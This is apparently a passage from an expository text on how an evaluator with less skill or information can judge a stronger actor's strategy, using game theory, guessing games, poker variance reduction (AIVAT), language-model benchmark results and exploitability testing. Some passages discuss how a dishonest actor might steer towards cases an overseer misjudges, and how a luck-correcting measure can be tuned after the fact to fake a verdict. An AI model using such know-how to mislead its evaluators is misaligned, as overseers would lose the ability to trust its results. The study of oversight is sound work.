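A game with 100 players and two options each has about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, far too many to list, but a short program may still compute the payoffs for any one of them. If every player has settled on one option, we can easily check for equilibrium by switching each player's choice in turn and seeing whether that player gains. If the players randomize, an exact check may have to average over all 10³⁰ outcomes. Rubinstein (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*, notes that computing an exact best response in such games is hard for PP, a class that includes questions such as whether more than half of all possible inputs pass a test. This makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Grant Schoenebeck and Salil Vadhan worked out how the difficulty of checking an equilibrium changes with the precision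 required.

Checking a move is much easier if a small error is allowed. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the average of 10,000 randomly drawn outcomes is usually within 0.01 of the true figure. Finding an approximate equilibrium can be much harder than checking one this way. Rubinstein proved that it is hard for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but probably can't be solved quickly. The theorem is narrow, since it allows 10,000 options per player and an error of only one hundred-millionth of the payoff range.

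For some kinds of equilibrium, it is harder to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium than to find an equilibrium. Suppose two partners each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since neither partner gains by switching alone. But if the other partner might choose A by mistake, A is the better choice. A *perfect equilibrium* is one that still makes sense when every player has a tiny chance of making any mistake, so both choosing B is not a perfect equilibrium.

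*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking whether given strategies form a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, even with three players who all receive the same payoff and none of whom randomizes. Finding a perfect equilibrium in the same games is easy and can be done by allowing for small mistakes and picking the combination of strategies with the highest shared payoff. A checker must instead decide whether some pattern of tiny mistakes supports a combination that someone else chose. Anagnostides and colleagues compare this to checking whether someone else's program ever stops. An evaluator could compute a perfect equilibrium independently, but a mismatch would not show that the given strategies fail the test, because a game can have several perfect equilibria.

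An evaluator who sees a surprising action might ask whether any equilibrium includes it. In two-player zero-sum games, linear programming answers this efficiently if the options are few enough to list. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that the question is NP-hard for two-player games in general. They built a game from a logical formula, with one safe option and many risky ones that stand for parts of a solution. If the formula has a solution, the game has an equilibrium in which the players use the risky options that make up that solution and earn 1 each. If it has none, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe and earn 0. To tell whether a risky option is ever reasonable, the evaluator would have to find out whether the formula can be solved. Bargaining is not zero-sum, so an evaluator has no general guarantee of quickly learning whether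 an odd offer could belong to a sensible strategy.

Lowering the standard does not always make checking easier either. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) require only that no player choose an option strictly worse than all their others, given what everyone else does. Deciding whether a compactly described game has any combination of choices that meets this standard is NP-complete, just as it is when every player must choose a best response. A complete combination is easy to check, but an evaluator who sees only the actor's choice would have to work out whether any choices by the other players would make the combination acceptable. That cannot be easy in general, because if it were, trying each of the actor's options would be an easy way to decide whether the game has any acceptable combination.

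The problem becomes easy if some players are exempt. When each player has ten options, Ahunbay and colleagues show how to efficiently find a combination in which 90% of the players avoid their worst option, but guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. If the players must instead choose their best option, the limit is 10%.

### From worst cases to everyday judgment

These theorems describe how the work grows in the hardest cases as the board grows, but the games people play have a fixed size. Lichtenstein and Sipser point out that a large enough table could in principle list a winning strategy for Go on the usual 19 × 19 board, and that their result has no direct bearing on play from an empty board. Generalized checkers is EXPTIME-complete, yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues computed in 2007 that the ordinary 8 × 8 game is a draw with best play. Chess programs judge moves far better than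 any person, despite the theorem about n × n boards.

A huge number of possible lines of play does not make a game hard either. Fraenkel gives the example of nim, in which players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last token wins. Even moderately sized nim games have more possible moves than chess, but a winning move is easy to recognize. A move wins if, when the remaining pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, every column contains an even number of 1s. For example, from piles of 3, 4 and 5, reducing the 3 to 1 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which pass the test. The evaluator does not have to consider any of the opponent's replies. Some questions are easy even in hard games. In generalized checkers, an evaluator can tell in polynomial time whether a player can capture all the opponent's pieces in one turn, and can therefore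 catch some disastrous moves without solving the game.

The theorems also do not measure any difference between the actor and the evaluator. If a position is too hard for any computer to solve, the actor has not solved it either and must have chosen the move by some imperfect method. An evaluator with the same method and as much time could judge the move about as well as the actor did. The overseer's difficulty comes from having less skill, time or information than the actor.

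Worst cases matter more when an opponent or a dishonest actor is looking for them. The Go position with the channels is very unlikely to arise by chance, but someone who knows which positions the evaluator misjudges can steer towards them. The theorems show that no efficient evaluator can be exactly right about every position in the hardest of these games, so on large enough boards there must be positions it misjudges. They do not show how hard those positions are to find or to reach in play.

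Each theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the rules, the options and the payoffs, but in war and bargaining the evaluator has to estimate all three before any calculation can begin.

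## How deeply an evaluator must model the opponent

An evaluator who knows the rules, the options and the payoffs still has to predict the opponent, who may be trying to predict the actor. Economists study this problem with the guessing game, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins.

A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so names 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way names two thirds of 33, which is 22. Further steps give 15, 10, 7 and so on towards 0. If players may name fractions, the only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because if everyone settled on a higher number, each player could gain by naming a lower one.

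*Level-k* models describe players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-k player believes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and plays the best response, which in this game is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

In *cognitive-hierarchy* models, each player expects a mix of players from all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which the number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. If people take 1.5 steps on average, there are three level-1 players for every two level-0 players. A level-2 player then expects an average of 40 and names 27 instead of 22, and a level-3 player names 24 instead of 15.

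Suppose players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average number. In a large group where everyone else names 33, a player who names 22 wins because the target is almost exactly 22. A grader who stops at one step of reasoning believes the right answer was 33 and marks 22 as too low. A grader who insists on equilibrium marks it as too high, believing the right answer was 0, even though a player who named 0 would have finished last.

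### How many steps people take

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play the two-thirds game in four groups. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of about $13 per round. The average guess in the first round was 36.73, so the best guess was about 25. Nobody guessed 0. About a quarter of the guesses were close to the two-step answer, and no more than a tenth reflected three steps or more.

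Guesses fell as players saw the results of earlier rounds, and in one group the average dropped from 39.7 to 16.7. But the players did not reason more deeply, since the most common guess was still about two steps below the previous round's average. Zero was never the best reply, so the equilibrium grader would have been wrong in every round.

A player's reasoning can't be inferred from their number alone, because someone can name 33 after a step of reasoning or on a whim. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) addressed this by putting 72 students in teams of two. Each student sent their partner a suggested number and an argument for it, and research assistants judged the depth of reasoning from the messages. The average suggestion was 36.56, almost the same as Nagel's figure. Eleven students showed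 no strategic reasoning, and three identified the equilibrium. The 35 students who indicated what they expected of unthinking players put the average at about 58, higher than the 50 assumed in the textbook model.

A second game in the same study shows how badly a grader can misjudge a player's depth of reasoning from their choice. Ten boxes in a row contain the amounts 19 down to 11, followed by 20. Players receive the amount in the box they choose, plus a bonus of 20 if it is immediately to the left of their opponent's box. Someone who expects the opponent to take 20 should choose 11, someone who expects 11 should choose 12, and so on, reaching 19 after nine steps. Many students chose 19, but few people reason nine steps ahead. Of the 31 students whom the assistants judged to be non-strategic, eight chose 19, presumably because it was a large amount.

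People also adjust their guesses to their opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that the same people guessed lower against language models than against other people, mostly because more of them chose 0. A grader would need to know which opponents a player faced before scoring the guess.

### How language models play

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five 2024 models descriptions of opponents that matched groups from earlier experiments with people. The models adjusted their guesses to how sophisticated the opponents sounded, but most guessed lower than people had. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) puts their guesses at around 18, compared with 37 for people. In Nagel's first round, 18 would have been well below the best number. HSE University's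 *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the models often lose because they expect people to reason more logically than people do. However, Lu's *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that model-based players took between zero and one step of reasoning, fewer than people do, so the result seems to depend on the models and the set-up.

Models released up to July 2026 were not clearly better at this. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against the recorded guesses of real people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17% of their sessions, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%. Win rates depend on group size, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentages themselves. Knowing economic theory is evidently a different skill from predicting what people will do, since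 GPT-4.1 won about twice as often as GPT-5.4 but answered only 78.4% of a set of economics olympiad questions correctly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-5.4.

### What the evaluator has to reconstruct

In the guessing game, the evaluator mainly needs to know how deeply the other players reason. For the night river crossing, the evaluator has to work out what the enemy knows, what it wants (to hold the bank or to save its army for later), and how capable it is (for example, whether it can move its reserves in the dark). The evaluator also has to work out what the enemy believes about the officer, since an enemy that expects a feint will keep its reserves where they are.

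The evaluator also needs to know what evidence the officer had. If a reliable scout mistakenly reported a thin line, the plan may have been a good decision that failed. If nobody had scouted the line, the same plan was closer to a gamble.

An opponent's actions may not show how many steps ahead it reasons. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes a bargaining game in which two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims exceed the pool. Suppose there are ten items and an unthinking player claims six. A player who reasons one step ahead expects that claim and takes the remaining four. A player who reasons two steps ahead expects a claim of four and so claims six. An evaluator who sees a claim of six can't tell whether the player reasoned about its opponent at all.

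An evaluator can fail through lack of skill or lack of information, and Zhang and Sarkar's experiment helps separate the two. They tested four language models on four games in which each depth of reasoning, from one to ten steps, had its own correct move. When they told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the four chose the correct move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short.

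In another version, the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. Accuracy stayed above 80% in one game but fell to 10–18% in a second and below 3% in a third. The past moves were regular enough to reveal the opponent's depth reliably, so the models had the information but failed to use it. Sometimes they identified the opponent correctly and then played the wrong move. When the past moves were more random, accuracy fell because they contained less information.

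An evaluator who lacks skill can use more computing time, consult an expert or have an assistant work out the opponent's replies. One who lacks information needs records of the opponent's past play, the actor's notes or the hidden cards, revealed after the hand. These remedies are not interchangeable, because more thinking will not reveal the hidden cards and records of past play are of little use to an evaluator who cannot work out the best reply to that play.

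### The same chess move for different players

The actor's own skill matters too, even in chess, where nothing on the board is hidden. A chess engine rates a move assuming that both sides will play the best moves afterward, but a beginner who makes the recommended move may not find the next one.

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) models how likely players are to find the best move, assuming that it is easier to find when it is much better than the second best. When the difference is half a pawn, the model gives a beginner a 62% chance of finding the best move and an expert a 99% chance. Over eight such moves, four by each side, the chance of getting the whole sequence right falls to 2% for the beginner and 95% for the expert. After applying the model to about 9,500 positions from top-level games, Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often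 have little practical value for non-experts. The study assumed these skill levels without testing players.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, did test players. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict what people of a given rating would play and how their games would end. The model could recommend the move with the best expected result if a person of that rating played the rest of the game. In simulations from 500,000 positions, these moves led to wins more often than those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The advantage was over 2 percentage points for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3 points for strong ones (rated 2400).

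The researchers then recruited 20 club players for 600 games. Each game began just after a move by a person, by Stockfish or by the new method, and the participant continued against a program that imitates human play. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the new method's moves than after Stockfish's, by more than 35 percentage points in the weakest group. The strongest players did equally well after both. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points, so the usual difference is much smaller.

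The best advice also depended on how often the adviser would step in again. In simulated games where the adviser chose a large share of the moves, Stockfish's choices gave better results because a strong player could follow them up. An evaluator rating a move or a plan of attack therefore needs to know who will carry out the steps that follow.

### Exploiting an opponent without taking too much risk

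Once an actor has a model of the opponent, it must decide how far to trust it. In the bluffing game worked through earlier, the equilibrium actor bluffs with half the losing hands and earns 0.75 chips per game whatever the opponent does. Suppose the actor predicts that the opponent will call only 40% of bets. This table shows the actor's average earnings at three bluffing rates:

| Losing hands the actor bluffs | If the prediction is right | In the worst case |
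|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At every bluffing rate above 50%, the actor risks five times as much as it could gain. If a wrong prediction leads to the worst case, extra bluffing is worthwhile only when the actor is more than 83% sure of the prediction.

In 2007, the computer scientists Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling turned this reasoning into a method for poker programs called the *restricted Nash response*. The program assumes that the opponent follows the model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most, then solves the resulting game. In the bluffing game, the program bluffs at the equilibrium rate if that probability is below 83% and always bluffs if it is above. Full-scale poker has many more decisions, which allows compromises between these extremes. The researchers found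 that giving up a little profit against the modelled opponent could make a program much harder to exploit.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm later studied *safe exploitation*, which takes advantage of an opponent in a repeated game while still guaranteeing at least the equilibrium value on average. This is possible when the opponent makes mistakes that lose chips even against equilibrium play, such as folding a hand that cannot lose. Once such mistakes have gained the actor 0.25 chips in expectation, rather than through luck, the actor can safely play one game of constant bluffing. In the bluffing game, calling too often or too rarely loses the opponent nothing on average against an equilibrium actor, so exploiting either mistake always involves some risk.

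### Does the evaluator have to reason as deeply as the actor?

A grader can judge an actor who reasons more deeply, as long as the grader predicts the other players correctly. The depth needed for that prediction depends on those players. The one-step grader marks 22 as an error because that grader predicts them incorrectly. An actor who takes ten steps names 1, which would have lost badly in Nagel's first round, and a grader who takes two steps can see that this is too low.

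An evaluator can also use records of past guesses instead of reasoning about the opponent. Two thirds of Nagel's 1995 average is 24.5, and two thirds of the average suggestion in the 2026 experiment is 24.4, so a grader could have marked the new guesses accurately by taking two thirds of the old average. But the records have to come from similar people. An earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues were repeating had an average of 43.93, which puts the best number at about 29.

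If the actor explains its reasoning, a shallow evaluator can check a long argument one step at a time. "They will expect 50, so they will say 33, so I should say 22" takes two multiplications to check. Zhang and Sarkar examined Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning and found that its mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from errors within a step. Choosing where to stop requires evidence about the opponent, so the evaluator needs to examine that choice most closely.

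An evaluator can judge some moves without modeling the opponent. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so naming a higher number is never better than naming 67, yet a tenth of Nagel's players did so. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 cannot lose. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0 in the two-player game, and all five language models they tested also missed it. A grader who knows this argument can correct all of them. A later section covers strategies with a guarantee against every possible opponent, which extend this idea to harder games.

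Shallow evaluation is least reliable when the opponent learns. In the group whose average fell from 39.7 to 16.7, the best guess fell from 26 to 11 in four rounds, so a grader still using the first-round figures would have marked the best fourth-round guesses as far too low. Simulated players may not reveal this problem. People typically give less as the rounds go on in a game about contributing to a shared fund, but when Teo had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play ten rounds of one, their contributions stayed level or rose.

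## Judging by results: luck, repetition and events that happen once

An evaluator who can't predict how an opponent will respond can let the opponent respond and see who wins. Counting wins takes no understanding of the game, so a weak player can use it to judge a much stronger one. But the evaluator needs enough games to separate skill from luck, and opponents good enough to punish mistakes.

### Strength that observers could not see in the moves

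In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by playing against itself. Over three weeks it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. The researchers paid Niemeijer extra for each win or draw and told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly.

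If the two players had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in only about one in 3,900 such series. This figure assumes that the games were independent. They were not, because Niemeijer was learning as he played, but his learning should have made it harder for the program to win.

Stratego players thought some of Ataraxos's gambles were arrogant, and it made bluffs that people consider far too risky. It also struck them as "preternaturally lucky", because it always seemed to have the right pieces in the right places. An expert grading those gambles one at a time would probably have marked many of them down. But Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship, too many for luck to be a plausible explanation.

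Generals.io is an online war game in which two players spread armies across a grid, see only the cells next to their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that learned only from winning and losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first score is overwhelming evidence that the agent was the stronger player, since an equally matched player would do that well less than once in 100 trillion attempts. The second is much weaker evidence, with a probability of about 3%. Over two months, the agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. The researchers point out that the standings are one continuous record and not ten separate tests.

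They also looked inside the agent's neural network for components a person could interpret. Most of those they examined had no clear function, but one seemed to track where the enemy's base might be. When the armies had met but the base was still hidden, it focused on the correct small patch of the map on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This explains very little about how the agent wins, but we can count its wins without knowing how it gets them.

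### Outcome bias

People also judge decisions by a single result, which is much less reliable. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 40 people about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, a gamble worth $240 on average. Participants rated the quality of the man's thinking from −30 to 30, knowing that he had no more relevant information than they did. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200. He then averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

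This is *outcome bias*, which means letting a result affect how we judge a decision when the result gives no information about how good the decision was. In another experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions, including one to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, but those seven showed the bias anyway.

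Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

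Baron and Hershey accept a result as fair evidence if the actor knew something that the evaluator did not, or if similar decisions will come up again and the result helps to reveal the odds. They add that results are especially useful when actors have a reason to mislead the evaluator about what they knew. If a night river crossing succeeds, for example, a commander who never saw the scout's report gains some reason to think the report was sound, but one who had read it and already knew the odds learns nothing about the quality of the decision.

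An overseer who knows less than the actor is in the first commander's position, so the overseer can learn something from results. How much depends on how much luck affects them.

### How much luck hides in poker

Over seven days in 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Even so, *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

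In Burch and colleagues' tests with poker programs, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. The standard error, which is the typical error in an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands. Over 80,000 hands, that is about 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so Claudico's loss was only about two standard errors from zero.

Smaller differences in skill take much longer to detect. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's winnings at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands. An edge of that size would be two standard errors from zero after about 270,000 hands, which would take more than three weeks at Claudico's pace. The match that established the program Libratus as superhuman took 20 days. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that four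 professionals played in parallel from morning to evening for a $200,000 prize pool.

Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost an average of 7 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. The standard error was 8.8, so it could have been a poor player or an excellent one. After its developers adjusted for luck, the result was a gain of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. A player who only breaks even would do that well about 3% of the time. The adjusted result showed that Pluribus was superhuman, though by a much narrower statistical margin than the Generals.io agent's 189–67.

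### How AIVAT removes luck

The developers of Pluribus used AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues had introduced. The method needs a record of the game, the actor's strategy, and a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth, but not the opponent's strategy.

AIVAT begins by replacing the observed result with an average over all the hands the actor could have held. It weights each hand by the probability that the actor would have received it and then played the same way. Because the opponent can't see the actor's cards, they would have acted identically in every case, so their strategy cancels out.

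It then corrects for the cards. Suppose the next card is a heart one time in four, and that the actor's position is worth 6 chips after a heart and 2 chips otherwise. Before the card, the position is worth 3 chips on average. If a heart comes, the actor has gained 3 chips by luck, so AIVAT subtracts 3. If not, it adds 1. It makes the same kind of correction when the actor's own strategy picks a move at random. The formula is:

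adjusted result = *R* + the sum of (*V*before − *V*after)

*R* is the average over possible hands. The sum has one term for each card dealt and each choice by the actor. *V*after is the estimated value once the card or choice is known, and *V*before is the average of those values over everything that could have happened at that point.

In the bluffing game, the equilibrium actor bets every winning hand and half the losing ones, and earns 0.75 chips per game on average. As explained earlier, the actor's range after a bet is worth 1 chip whether the opponent calls or folds, so *R* is 1. After a check, the actor must have a losing hand, so *R* is 0. The actor bets three quarters of the time, so the value before the choice is 0.75. The correction is therefore 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 after a bet and 0.75 − 0 = +0.75 after a check.

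| What happened | Raw result | *R* | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor checks a loser | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| Actor bets a winner, opponent folds | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Actor bets a winner, opponent calls | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Actor bluffs, opponent folds | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Actor bluffs, opponent calls | −1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The raw results range from −1 to 2, but the adjusted result is correct after a single game.

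The value estimates do not have to be right for the average score to be right. Suppose the evaluator thinks a bet is worth only 0.6. The value before the choice is then 0.45, so a game with a bet scores 0.85 and a game with a check scores 0.45. Since the actor bets three quarters of the time, the average is still 0.75. Bad estimates make the scores more variable, but they do not shift the average, because *V*before is the average of the possible values of *V*after. Burch and colleagues proved this in general. Players therefore can't improve their expected score by changing their play to suit the measure.

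In full-scale two-player poker, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the result per hand by 68%, from about 13 big blinds to 4. The number of hands required depends on the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a strong professional's edge would take about 26,000 hands instead of 270,000. Burch and colleagues achieved this with crude estimates from a much simpler version of the game. In a tiny form of poker, with near-perfect estimates and two identical players, the reduction was 99.8%. It fell to between 48% and 75% when one player called or raised at random, because the estimates no longer matched that player's behaviour.

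AIVAT does not remove the influence of the opponent. If the actor in the bluffing game always bluffs, the adjusted result is 1 when the opponent folds and 0.5 when the opponent calls. The average depends on how often the opponent calls, so an evaluator who has only seen the opponent fold will overrate the actor.

Most of the benefit of correcting for luck comes from knowing the actor's strategy. Kim and Sandholm had the records of Pluribus's 10,000 hands but not the probabilities behind its choices, so they could correct only for the cards. An older method estimated Pluribus's result at −9.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.5. Their own method, which gives less weight to hands whose value estimates are uncertain, gave −2.2 with a standard error of 7.5. It needed 43% fewer hands than weighting every hand equally, at the risk of a slight bias, but only about a quarter fewer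 than simply counting chips. Neither estimate was precise enough to show whether Pluribus was a winning player. An overseer who can obtain the actor's probabilities may therefore learn far more from the same games than one who sees only the moves.

### Fixing the yardstick in advance

AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses the value estimates without looking at the results. Suppose the evaluator of the bluffing game has seen four games and the actor bet in all of them, which happens about a third of the time. If the evaluator then sets the value of a bet at 8 chips, the value before the choice is 6, and each game scores 1 + 6 − 8 = −1. If the evaluator sets it at −8, each game scores 3. Either way, the four scores are identical, so the measurement appears precise.

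Kim and Sandholm did this on a large scale with the Pluribus records. They gave each situation in the analysis its own adjustable value and first tuned the values to make the scores as uniform as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are the others' losses. In a second experiment, they tuned the values separately for each player, once to make the player appear to win and once to make the player appear to lose. The results appeared to prove that every player had both won and lost. Without tuning, the probability of getting even the weakest of these results by luck would have been below 10⁻⁶³.

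They conclude that an evaluator must fix the value estimates before seeing the games. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. A misleading verdict is most likely when someone with a stake in it chooses the estimates after seeing the data. Outside poker, a military headquarters that decides after a battle which hills were worth holding can present the same battle as a success or a failure.

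The choice between reasonable measures can also change how certain a verdict looks. Straka and colleagues recalculated the ratings of everyone on the Generals.io ladder in several ways, and their agent came first each time. The chance that some other player deserved an equal or higher rating was 0.3% under a common rating formula that reflected roughly the last 40 games, but 25% when the same formula reflected only the last ten or so.

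### Language models at the poker table

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to score language models over 5,000 hands each against their near-equilibrium program. The best result in March 2026 was GPT-5.3's loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 3. The much older GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as a program that always folds. Even with AIVAT's adjustment for luck, 5,000 hands were too few to rank the leading models. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 ± 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 ± 8.6, so either might be the better player.

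In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 ± 2.8. The researchers then added a program that described each situation, selected relevant advice written by expert players, and narrowed the model's options to reasonable ones. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 ± 2.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.7 ± 6.4. For comparison, Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, had lost 19.4. These scores may understate what later models can do.

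The expert rules, playing without a language model, lost 13.2 ± 1.9. GPT-5.5 without help had the same score, although the two presumably make different mistakes. A score doesn't identify the cause of a loss. Provost and colleagues had to read GPT-5.3's written reasoning to discover that it misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by getting wrong whether they were the same suit. In one hand that Li and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described them as a king and a queen with no pair. Improving these models would require knowing how much they lose by misreading cards and how much by poor strategy. As noted earlier, the scores also leave out frequency mistakes.

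### Weak opponents, rare disasters and single events

A long winning record can mislead if the opponents are weak. In 2022 DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 games on a public website. Sokota and colleagues note that most players had already left the site and that the remaining opponents were far below the top level. They also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each of five older programs, but its developers treat this only as a sanity check. Even a program with a winning record against excellent players can have a flaw that a purpose-built opponent would find, as the next section shows.

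A long series of tests can also miss a rare disaster. Suppose a strategy gains 1 point in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and loses 2,000 points in the other. It loses about 1 point per round on average, but there is a 61% chance that an evaluator who watched 500 rounds would see only gains. An opponent who knew what triggered the disaster could cause it in the first round.

All this testing was possible because losing did little harm. The Generals.io agent lost 201 rated games, and the language models lost only play money. But an army that tests a bad plan by carrying it out loses soldiers, and a company that tests a bad negotiator on its largest contract may not survive.

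Wars also provide few results. Suppose one officer's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's succeed 40% of the time, and a commander has no idea which officer is in charge. One success raises the probability that the better officer is in charge from 50% to 60%. To be 95% sure, the commander would need to see eight more successes than failures, which would take the better officer about 40 plans on average. No officer leads 40 comparable river crossings against the same enemy, and an enemy that had seen a few of them would change its defences.

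AIVAT can't make up for the missing repetitions, because it requires knowing the probability of each chance event and what the actor would have done in situations that never arose. After a river crossing, nobody can say how likely the enemy's reserves were to be somewhere else that night. In a large business deal, the evaluator may not even be able to score the one result, because a company that sells itself may never learn how much more the buyer would have paid.

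## Testing a strategy by searching for the reply that beats it

An evaluator can test an actor's strategy without a real opponent by holding the strategy fixed, searching for the reply that does best against it, and measuring how far the strategy's payoff falls below the equilibrium value. If the search finds the best response, this shortfall is the strategy's exploitability. A weaker reply gives only a lower bound, so the true exploitability may be larger.

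In the bluffing game, an equilibrium actor earns 0.75 chips per game. Suppose an evaluator is testing an actor who bluffs with 60% of losing hands. Against an opponent who always folds, the actor earns 0.80, so an evaluator who tried only that reply would miss the flaw in the strategy. Against an opponent who always calls, the actor earns only 0.70, which proves an exploitability of at least 0.05. No mixture of folding and calling does better for the opponent, so the exploitability is exactly 0.05.

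### Why attacking a strategy is easier than designing one

An attacker needs to find only one reply that beats the designer's strategy, which has to hold up against every reply. The designer also has to solve for both sides at once, because each player's best choice depends on the other's. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that freezing the designer's strategy turns the two-player game into a single-player problem that standard learning methods can handle.

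The search needs the whole strategy, including what the actor would do with hands it doesn't hold. A record of past play shows only what the actor did with the cards it was dealt. The strategy must also stay the same during the search. A program with fixed settings can follow the same strategy through a million repetitions of the same question, but a staff officer would get tired and start changing the answers.

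### Local best response, step by step

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called *local best response*. The attacker plays ordinary hands of poker against the program and works as follows:

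1. At the start of a hand, the attacker lists the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, removes those that include its own cards, and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, the attacker asks how likely the program was to take that action with each possible pair. It multiplies each pair's probability by the answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the program's exact range.
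3. The attacker calculates its chance of winning against that range if nobody bets again.
4. For each bet it might make, the attacker asks which hands the program would fold, and calculates its chance of winning against the hands that remain.
5. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain, or folds if no action has a positive one.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. If the attacker bets 10 chips, the program folds half its hands, and the attacker has a 20% chance of winning against the rest. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 3 chips, so the attacker checks. If the program folded 70% of its hands instead, and the attacker's chance against the rest were still 20%, the bet would be worth 5.8 chips, so the attacker would bet and profit from the program's excessive folding.

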